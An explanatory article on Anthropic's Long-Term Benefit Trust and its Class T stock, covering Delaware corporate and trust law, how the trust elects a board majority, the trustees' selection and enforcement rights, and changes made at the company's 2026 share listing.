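# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its Class T stock

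## What the trust is and why Anthropic created it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who have the power to choose most of the board of directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. This power comes from Class T stock, a class of Anthropic shares that only the trust holds. Class T stock carries no right to dividends or any other part of the company's wealth, and the trustees should have no financial stake in Anthropic either. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023, while it was still private, and changed several of the rules around it when it listed its shares in November 2026.

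Anthropic created the trust because the people who run or own any company developing powerful AI can later drop the safeguards it has promised. These safeguards are technical or policy limits on what the company's models may do or on when it may train and release them.

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, and set rules for customers, such as a contract term that forbids using the model for mass surveillance. They can also put conditions on their own conduct, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate protections were in place. A company can undo any of these safeguards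 from the inside, since engineers can retrain a model, lawyers can redraft a contract, and whoever adopted a policy can usually replace it.

Outsiders have trouble even finding out whether a company has kept its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments of 2023. The average score for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a company that scored zero may have kept its commitment without disclosing it. But outsiders cannot enforce a commitment if they cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

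### Self-binding and its trade-off

Self-binding means acting now to make a commitment hard to abandon later. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited* (Jon Elster, 2000) describes how people bind themselves by removing an option, penalizing it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists. People do this because they expect to be overtaken by passion or to change their preferences. For a company, a change of preferences is the more obvious danger. Directors may make a promise sincerely but want something else three years later, when a rival is ahead and they have new investors to satisfy. The directors themselves may also have been replaced by then.

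*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an actor makes a commitment only when going back on it would be impossible or would significantly harm the actor. By that standard, a policy on a company's website is a weak commitment, since the main consequence of dropping it is embarrassment.

In the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes Spinoza's observation that Ulysses' sailors refused to untie him despite all his orders and threats. An organisation that wants to bind itself also needs people who can refuse an instruction from the top and keep their positions. Anthropic's design gives this role to the trustees. Elster came to doubt how well the story fits politics. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he recalls a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics never want to tie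 their own hands, only those of others. Elster calls this too stark but nearer the truth than his own earlier view. The same doubt applies to Anthropic. Its founders bound investors who had not yet bought in and directors who had not yet taken office. It is less clear whether they bound themselves as tightly, particularly since the listing, when a company they own received a share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

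Any such arrangement has to be hard to undo, but it is difficult to decide how hard. *Amendment* (Suber, 1999) describes this trade-off for national constitutions. If nobody can lawfully change a constitution, it cannot adapt and pressure for revolution builds, but if changing it is too easy, a passing majority can rewrite it. Anthropic's trust would bind nobody if the company's board could abolish it at the next meeting, but making it impossible to alter would also make every drafting error and every bad choice of trustee permanent.

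The second danger has precedents. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, examines what it calls self-appointed mission guardians, people with power to override investors for the sake of a company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors of this kind. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, divestment and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and enabled the licensee to keep selling in perpetuity. At the AI company OpenAI, a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him.

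Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians with complete protection from investors can be worse than useless. They approve of the "kill switch" that Anthropic's designers kept, which, under the rules before the listing, let a large enough supermajority of stockholders end the trust without the trustees' consent. Two episodes are weak evidence for a general rule. They also support a different conclusion, that legal entrenchment may be less effective than either its critics or its designers suppose, because in both cases the guardians had firm legal powers and still lost, once to a parent company and once to a workforce.

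### How stockholders steer a board

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, like most large American companies, and Delaware law provides the legal mechanisms that the trust uses. Stockholders elect a board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The board appoints the officers, most importantly the chief executive, and the officers hire everyone else. The basic rules are in the charter, a public document that the company files with the state.

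A company's charter may divide its stock into classes with different rights. Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a class to have full, limited or no voting powers. A company can therefore separate voting power from financial return, as Anthropic has done with two of its classes. Class T stock elects directors but earns nothing. Strategic partners hold Class N stock, which shares fully in the company's gains but ordinarily has no vote.

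Two further rules protect a class of this kind. First, only stockholders can remove a director, so neither the chief executive nor the other directors can fire a director chosen by the trust. A legal note on Mondaq explains this rule with a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Second, the provision reproduced in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024) gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm the powers of their shares. This vote helps the trust protect its stock, but it does not cover changes to the Trust Agreement, the separate contract that governs the trust.

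When Anthropic announced the trust, it gave three reasons why directors of an ordinary company have an incentive to pursue profit: stockholders elect and remove them, stockholders can sue them for breach of their fiduciary duties (the legal duties of care and loyalty), and companies often pay them in stock. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no such rights. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially.

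Stockholders' good intentions may do little to prevent a company from causing harm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of how companies come to act amorally. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits through some harmful practice. A stockholder with a tiny holding knows that their decision alone will not determine the outcome, feels little responsibility for the harm, and sells. Directors who want to keep control can foresee this, so they adopt the harmful practice first. Many boards do the same even without a bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

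Hart and Zingales had companies with many scattered stockholders in mind. According to the Harvard chapter, which discussed Anthropic as a private company, the pressure at Anthropic would come instead from employees with equity and from large technology partners. Anthropic now has public stockholders as well, but the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so a bidder could buy every publicly traded share and still lack a majority.

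### What a public benefit corporation permits

Anthropic first responded to this pull by organizing as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors, under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors may therefore delay a lucrative model because it looks dangerous, without having to claim that the delay will pay for itself.

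The form lets directors pursue the stated public benefit but does little to compel them. They owe no duty to members of the public who would gain from that benefit. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only a stockholder with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance. For a private company the threshold is 2% of the shares, which was roughly $19 billion of stock at the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) reported for its May funding round. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83. The listing made such a suit far easier to bring, but the plaintiff must still be an investor, and investors have the least reason to complain that a company was careless in pursuing profit.

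Giving up public benefit corporation status has also become easier. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware abolished the supermajority vote a company previously needed to convert to or from that status.

A Delaware court first ruled on these directors' duties on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes the case. A privately held public benefit corporation had accepted financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who negotiated it, and the court dismissed the claims under the lenient test above. The three lawyers, whose firm also advises Anthropic, welcome the protection and flexibility this gives to careful boards. But the ruling would protect a board that released a profitable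 model, after weighing the risks and following a proper process, as much as one that held it back.

### Anthropic's reasons for adding a trust

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it announced the trust, writing that the legal form allowed directors to consider the public but did not make them answerable to it or give them any incentive to act on its behalf.

Anthropic's underlying argument for the trust concerns externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that suit them, but someone who breathes a factory's smoke cannot. Anthropic reasoned that the larger a company's externalities, the worse the normal rules of corporate governance serve outsiders. It thought that the externalities of AI might be larger than any before, from economic disruption to threats to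 humanity as a whole, and that law and custom were lagging behind. It intended the trust for extreme cases, such as making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they could otherwise be first to market. It did not expect the trust to involve itself in everyday business, where it thought that public benefit and commercial success mostly coincide.

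Anthropic's remedy was what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust elects and removes directors, as ordinary stockholders do, but its trustees do not get richer when the share price rises. It is a purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries, and its purpose is the same as the company's. This is a limited departure from normal practice, because the trustees' task is to see that Anthropic balances profit, public benefit and the interests of those it affects, and they have no mandate to put safety above everything else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

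Morley, Berger and Simmerman designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the founders also believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. This may well be right, but it can also be used to argue against any safeguard that would make the company lose ground to a competitor, and trustees who share the belief will find that argument hard to resist.

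Anthropic called the trust an experiment and declined for now to recommend it to others. It said one of the hardest design problems was making the structure "resilient to end runs" when nobody could expect to get it right on the first attempt. Its compromise was to phase in the trust's power while raising the supermajority needed for an override.

### From the 2021 committee to the 2026 listing

Anthropic began planning the trust soon after the company was founded. In 2021, it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to look for weaknesses in the plan and for suitable people. In May 2023, at the close of a later round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and to give the new investors a board seat of their own. It announced the trust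 publicly in September 2023.

The trust's share of the board then grew in steps. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026). Anthropic stated that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. One of them resigned the next month, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recorded the seat as still empty in early October.

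Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N stock. New share classes that came with the listing include the founders' Class F share and a Class E stock for employees, which carries votes only on limited matters.

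Anthropic describes the trustees' work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Trustees do not train models, write rules for customers or approve releases, so if the company is about to remove a safeguard, any influence they have over that decision depends on directors who may disagree with them. The listing has also changed who can take away the trustees' power if they try to intervene. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and the employees together can now overrule the trust.

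## How Class T stock elects a majority of the board

Class T stock now consists of a single share, which never expires. The trust held 1,000 shares until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The change did not affect the trust's power, because the trust still holds every vote in the class. Unlike the present share, the original Class T stock carried some economic rights, but Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these were limited and represented a very small financial claim.

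Anthropic's board has two groups of seats, each elected by different stockholders, whereas at most companies every voting share counts towards every seat. To fill a Class T seat, the trustees choose a candidate and the trust votes its share. The candidate wins because nobody else has a vote in that class. Anthropic states in its S-1 that the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. That wording refers to the number of seats, so an empty seat does not reduce the number the trust may fill.

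The trust can generally remove a Class T director in the same way. Under Delaware law, when one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause, meaning without having to prove misconduct. So the founders cannot use their general vote to dismiss a Class T director whose decisions they dislike. The same rule prevents the trust from dismissing the directors whom the other stockholders elect.

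The Class T share carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, which include the election of the other directors and, at most companies, mergers and most charter amendments. The trust has a separate vote on charter changes that would harm the share, but it has to block any other decision through the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important company decisions, but the S-1's description of the share includes no such veto.

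There may also be limits on whom the trust can elect. loops noticed that the charter in force before the listing referred to an unpublished Voting Agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party, and suggested that the agreement might require the trust to fill seats in a particular way. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the S-1 exhibits that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026, which include the trust and founder agreements, the charter documents and the bylaws. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that since the listing one of the trust's four seats has been subject to an additional approval. If someone outside the trust must give that approval, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

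### The original schedule: one, two, then three of five seats

When Anthropic created Class T stock in May 2023, its board had five seats. The trust could elect one director at first, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The charter called the start of the last step the Final Phase-In Date. If D is the day on which the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, the rule was:

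Final Phase-In Date = the earlier of May 24, 2027, and D + 8 months

The fixed date, four years after the stock was created, was the latest the last step could take effect. Fundraising could bring that step forward, but only if the board made its determination before September 24, 2026.

Anthropic reached $6 billion long before the backstop date. It had raised only about $1.15 billion by the end of May 2023: $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 and $450 million in the round that closed that month. Much larger sums followed, chiefly from Amazon, which completed a $4 billion investment in March 2024. Eight months after a determination in March 2024 would be November 2024, two and a half years before the backstop date.

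The eight months ran from the board's determination, not from when the money arrived, so directors whom the trust had not chosen had some influence over when the trust could outvote them. They do not seem to have used it, since a November date leaves almost no gap between the Amazon investment and the determination.

### Four of seven seats

The board later grew to seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, when Anthropic was still private. The trust's share of the seats fell from 60% to 57%, but it kept a one-seat majority.

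Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of the other three directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the third, Yasmin Razavi.

Since the listing, a general vote of stockholders elects all three seats. The founders can decide that vote with their Class F share, and outside investors no longer have a seat that they alone fill. The S-1, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

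The listing left the choice of directors to the trust and the founders. Previously, investors chose one of the directors not elected by the trust, and that person might have sided with either the founders or the trust's four directors. Now the founders can choose all three of the others. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it is not required to have a majority of independent directors. If outsiders are to hold most of the seats, the trust will usually have to elect them.

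The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a wider power of appointment than Anthropic's trust, since it can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But the nonprofit also owns 26% of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the directors' decisions.

### Who has held the trust's seats

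Four people have joined the board who either certainly or probably owe their seats to the trust.

| Director | Joined | Left | Evidence that the trust made the appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 22, 2026 | Anthropic's announcement names the trust |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | | Anthropic's announcement names the trust |
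| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | February 13, 2026 | | Inferred; the announcement does not mention the trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | April 14, 2026 | | Anthropic's announcement names the trust |

The uncertainty over Liddell affects how to interpret Anthropic's claim, when Narasimhan joined, that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so Anthropic must have been counting at least four trust appointees. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are clearly three of them.

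loops identifies Liddell as the fourth by elimination. The common stockholders had two seats and the preferred stockholders one, and the Amodeis and Razavi filled those. Liddell must therefore have held a Class T seat. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who set out the record of appointments in a forum discussion, at first reached the same conclusion. He then changed his mind after another participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, suggested that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee.

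The earlier board gives some support to that suggestion. Just before Liddell arrived, the five directors were the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. The trust had been entitled to three of the five seats since November 2024, but Kreps and Hastings were its only known choices, and no seat was empty. Either the trust had not used its right to elect a third director, or one of the other three, plausibly Daniela Amodei, held a seat the trust controlled.

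loops was describing the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, which makes Liddell the more likely holder of a Class T seat by then. It is weaker evidence of whom Anthropic had in mind in April. If the company did count Daniela Amodei, the majority it announced included its own president, and the trust had brought in only three people from outside.

The trust was slow to use its power. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce such a majority until 17 months later. Kingston found it strange that even in 2026 the company's main description of the trust still used the future tense for this majority. The charter's schedule set only when the trustees were allowed to elect directors, and they still had to find suitable people and vote them in.

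The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned. loops presumes he resigned because of a conflict of interest. Four and a half months later, the trust had still not replaced him.

### What an empty seat does to the majority

When all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they agree. If one of the four resigns, the trust's directors lose their majority and the board is split three to three until the seat is filled. On the old board of five, a vacancy among the trust's three directors would have left two against two.

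Under Delaware's ordinary rule, a proposal needs the support of a majority of the directors present, so a tie defeats it. However, loops reports that the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei was both chief executive and a director.

To see how much this rule matters, suppose that the six directors split evenly, with the three Class T directors on one side:

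- **The executives propose to weaken a safeguard.** Under the ordinary rule the proposal fails by three votes to three. With the tie-break, the chief executive can pass it.
- **The Class T directors propose to delay a model.** The proposal fails under either rule, because a tie defeats it and the chief executive would not use a casting vote to rescue it.
- **The Class T directors propose to replace the chief executive.** He has an obvious conflict of interest, so he probably could not break the tie. If he still voted as an ordinary director, the proposal would fail by three to three. If he had to abstain altogether, it would pass by three to two.

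Without the tie-break, a vacancy means the Class T directors can no longer start something on their own, but they can still block a proposal that needs the board's approval. With the tie-break, they lose both abilities, except when the chief executive has a conflict. One resignation was therefore enough to turn a trust majority into a management majority on most questions until the trustees found a successor. For that reason, loops urged the trust to fill the seat.

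It is unclear whether the tie-break rule still applies after the listing. A new charter took effect in November, and loops was describing the September one. The cover of the S-1 summarises each class's votes without mentioning a casting vote for the chief executive, but this is weak evidence that the rule was removed, since a summary of stockholders' rights would have little reason to cover how directors break ties. If the rule was removed and the seat is still empty, the Class T directors can at least block what the other three propose.

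A Class T director who sides with the executives is worse for the trust than a vacancy. A vacancy can leave the board tied three to three, but a director who switches sides lets a full board approve the proposal four to three. The trust's majority depends on all four Class T directors agreeing. The trustees can choose people who seem likely to agree, but cannot vote in their place.

### What a majority of the board can do

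Four directors who agree can replace the chief executive, reject a budget, demand information from the executives, or adopt a policy that reserves certain decisions to the board. According to loops, before the listing, a simple majority could also issue new shares within the charter's limits, although issuing some shares without the approval of the investors' director would trigger protections against diluting earlier investors.

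If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would keep his vote as a director until the stockholders who elect that seat chose someone else. Since the listing, those stockholders have been the founders, including Amodei himself. The directors who dismissed him would have to keep working with him, and he would still help decide how to vote the founders' share.

Under Delaware law, a board majority ordinarily cannot amend the charter or merge the company without a stockholder vote. Anthropic's directors could not, for instance, add a safety rule to the charter on their own. They could adopt the rule as a board policy, but a later board could repeal it by an equally small majority.

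Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, loops notes, required certain matters to be approved either by 61% of the directors or by the director whom the preferred stockholders elected. A confidential agreement listed those matters. On a board of five, the trust's three directors would have made up only 60%, so they would have needed one more director's approval. Four directors on a board of seven would also have fallen short, at 57%, but loops found no such rule in the September 2026 charter.

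*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, found that changing the section on Class T stock required the approval of at least 75% of the board and a large majority of stockholders. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so the trust could have blocked a change to that section with two loyal directors, without a majority.

Most choices about safeguards never come before stockholders, and many may not reach the board. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told him he had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. The board has the authority to take them over, but four directors would have to learn of the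 release in time and agree to intervene. Until they did, the decision would stay with the executives.

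## Who the trustees are, how they are chosen and who can hold them to account

How well the trust works depends on how well its trustees judge people. In most trusts, the beneficiaries have a personal reason to watch the trustees. If a parent leaves money in trust for a child and the trustee gambles it away, the child can sue. Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else needs the right to sue.

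### A trust without beneficiaries

Courts traditionally refused to uphold a trust that had no beneficiaries, because nobody could ask a judge to enforce it. The main exception was charitable trusts, which a state's attorney general could sue to enforce on the public's behalf. Delaware has added another exception. A trust is valid under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, if it has a declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person benefits.

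The section also provides for an enforcer, a person who can take the trustees to court. The document that sets up the trust may name one. If it names nobody, or the last person named cannot or will not continue, the Delaware Court of Chancery can appoint someone. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, people can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest". The purpose of Anthropic's trust concerns all of humanity, so this condition excludes nearly everyone the trust exists to protect.

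The Delaware General Assembly revised the section in 2025, two years after Anthropic created its trust. The older version, in Justia's *2020 Delaware Code*, already let a trust's terms name someone to enforce it. The revision defined the role of enforcer. Enforcers are now fiduciaries by default, so they must use their power for the trust's purpose and not for private advantage. A trust's terms can remove that duty and can also give one person the exclusive right to sue. According to the law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update*, the changes also let purpose trusts settle administrative questions without the time and expense of a court case.

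An enforcer may also have a say in changing the trust. According to Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 3541* (2026), nobody may alter or eliminate a purpose trust's purpose except through a court procedure or a procedure based on written consent. If the trust has enforcers, the consent procedure requires each of them to agree or at least not object, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

### Who may take the trustees to court

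Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, disclosed in 2023 that the Trust Agreement gave enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of its equity for a sufficient period. They did not specify the percentage or the period.

Outsiders could not check the details for three years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from that period, criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. The agreement became public four days later, among the S-1 exhibits that Rijo lists. The lawyers' account describes the agreement as of 2023, and the published text prevails where the two differ.

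The enforcement clause looks odd because the trust exists to restrain the company and its investors, yet they are the only parties the lawyers named as able to sue the trustees. The usual reply is that this is ordinary trust law, since somebody must be able to enforce a purpose trust, and an enforcer can sue only over a breach of the trust's terms, not over a decision it dislikes. The provision in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025) supports part of this reply. It allows a settlor, the person who sets up a trust, to sue to enforce a noncharitable trust or to choose others to do so. If Anthropic counts as the settlor of its own trust, its right to sue is normal.

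The clause would also serve a proper purpose if a trustee took a bribe or used the Class T share to help a competitor. Anthropic and its investors would then have good reason to sue, and the public would benefit if they won.

However, the limit to breaches protects the trustees less than it seems to, because the trust's purpose covers profit as well as the mission. If the trustees elected directors who held back a lucrative model for a year, a group of large investors could claim that the trustees had ignored the profit side of their duty. The investors would probably lose if the trustees had weighed both profit and the mission, since courts seldom second-guess trustees who use their discretion in good faith. But the trustees have careers elsewhere, and even the threat of a lawsuit might make them more cautious.

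Trustees could also breach the trust's terms by being too passive, for example by leaving board seats empty for months or repeatedly re-electing directors who approve whatever the executives propose. Management would have no reason to complain, and most investors would not mind. Someone who feared the resulting AI model would have only a general public interest. The parties with the right to sue therefore have much more reason to sue trustees who do too much than trustees who do too little.

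Trust law does not require this imbalance, because Section 3556 lets the terms of a trust name almost anyone as enforcer. Anthropic could have added a university, a safety charity or a retired judge, but the 2023 account mentions no such enforcer. Under ordinary trust law somebody must hold the right to sue, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic gave the right to itself and its investors.

Anthropic's own right to sue the trustees has probably become harder to use as the trust's power has grown. The board would ordinarily decide whether to bring a case, but the trustees now elect the directors in four of its seven seats and can remove them.

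Stockholders have no such conflict, and a strategic partner that has held a large stake for a long time could be well placed to sue. The lawyers described the test in terms of equity, not votes, so non-voting Class N stock may count towards it. By the same reasoning, the founders' Class F share may not count because it has no economic rights, but any ordinary shares they own presumably would.

### Selection, pay and access to information

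Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search and interview process. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones. The company's lawyers compared this to the way a hospital's directors choose their successors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the lawyers did not describe any company veto.

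Each trustee serves a one-year term and needs the support of the others to stay on. The lawyers presented this as accountability, because it makes the trustees re-evaluate one another often. The trustees can let a colleague's term run out because that person has grown too close to management, or just as easily for raising too many awkward questions.

The rules on money are stricter. Anthropic said in July 2026, when it announced a new trustee, that the trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. The announcement does not give the amount or identify who sets it. A modest fee would give a trustee little reason to favour Anthropic, but a large one, combined with yearly terms, could make a trustee reluctant to challenge the company.

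A ban on equity also does not rule out other financial ties. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that will, among other things, donate to philanthropic organisations. Several current and former trustees have run nonprofits. A grant to a trustee's employer would not give the trustee any equity, but it could still make it harder for the trustee to oppose the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the fund as separate from the trust and reports no such grant.

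To judge directors and advise them, the trustees need to know what is happening inside the company. A separate agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, and the lawyers gave two examples:

- **Customer confidentiality.** Anthropic may withhold information to protect its customers' confidential information.
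- **Excessive cost.** It may refuse a request that would involve clearly unreasonable expense or effort, if this manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

The wording of the second exception favours the trustees, since the company would have to show more than inconvenience. The first could be a serious obstacle, because some safeguards are terms in contracts with customers. A trustee who asked whether Anthropic had relaxed its usage rules for a particular government agency might be asking for information the company can withhold. The right to ask also helps little with problems the trustees have not heard about, though the charter partly makes up for this by requiring Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain major actions.

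The trust also has an administrative trustee, a trust institution based in Delaware, which has no say in these matters and is not one of the five voting trustees. The lawyers designed its narrow powers to keep the trust subject to Delaware's laws and courts.

### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as voting trustees.

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
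| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
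| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | |

When Stubbs joined on October 21, 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat, according to Kahn.

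The trust has had fewer than its full five trustees for most of its existence. It had all five only until December 2023, and it had three from April 2024 until June 2025. It fell back to three in January 2026, when two founding trustees left and one new trustee joined. Bernanke's appointment in July brought it to four, and Cuéllar's departure in August reduced it to three again.

The trust made its most important decisions during these gaps. It had only three trustees when Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan each joined Anthropic's board. If the trustees decide by simple majority, a trustee had to persuade only one other to choose a director of one of the world's most valuable companies. Small groups can work well, but a group of three loses a third of its members, and their experience, whenever somebody leaves.

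### How much the trustees know about AI safety

Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trust is meant to consist of people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The first trustees came closest to this description. One of them, Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. No one with a comparable research record has joined since he left in April 2024.

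Cuéllar brought relevant policy experience to the trust. Anthropic (2026) noted that Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, the most advanced systems of their day, and had served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research. The trust lost this experience when Cuéllar left after seven months.

The four trustees of October 2026 come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs, the physicist, uses AI tools in research every day and has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible, which is a different subject from whether an AI model might deceive its developers. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. In July 2026, before Stubbs joined, Anthropic listed the trustees' collective experience as global health, national security,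 law, policy and economics, and did not mention AI safety.

The record of appointments supports Mowshowitz's doubts about the trust as an AI safety body. An argument over a safeguard may depend on a technical claim, such as that a new model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Trustees who cannot assess that claim have to rely on experts, and most of the experts with access to the model work for Anthropic. Still, trustees may not need to be AI researchers. A hospital's trustees can appoint good managers without knowing how to perform surgery, and Bernanke knows better than most people what it takes to run an institution in a crisis. Anthropic's trustees can also ask the company for resources, which might include technical help.

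### How independent the trustees are

Kevin Frazier, the Texas legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In his view, the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission, or it could raise questions about how independent the trustees are.

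Anthropic's founders had good reason to pick people who shared their concerns about AI, because a random set of eminent people might have cared more about growth. Only Shah remains of the five trustees the board picked, so the company's direct influence over the membership has faded. But that first group, or people it elected, chose every later trustee, after consulting the company each time. Neither the lawyers' account nor Anthropic's announcements mention a case in which the trustees appointed someone over the company's objections. The two sides may agree on what makes a good trustee, or the trustees may avoid candidates the company would oppose.

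In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Months earlier, Cuéllar had been one of the three trustees who chose Narasimhan and, probably, Liddell for the board. This is a concern because the trustees choose directors as a check on management, which Cuéllar has now joined.

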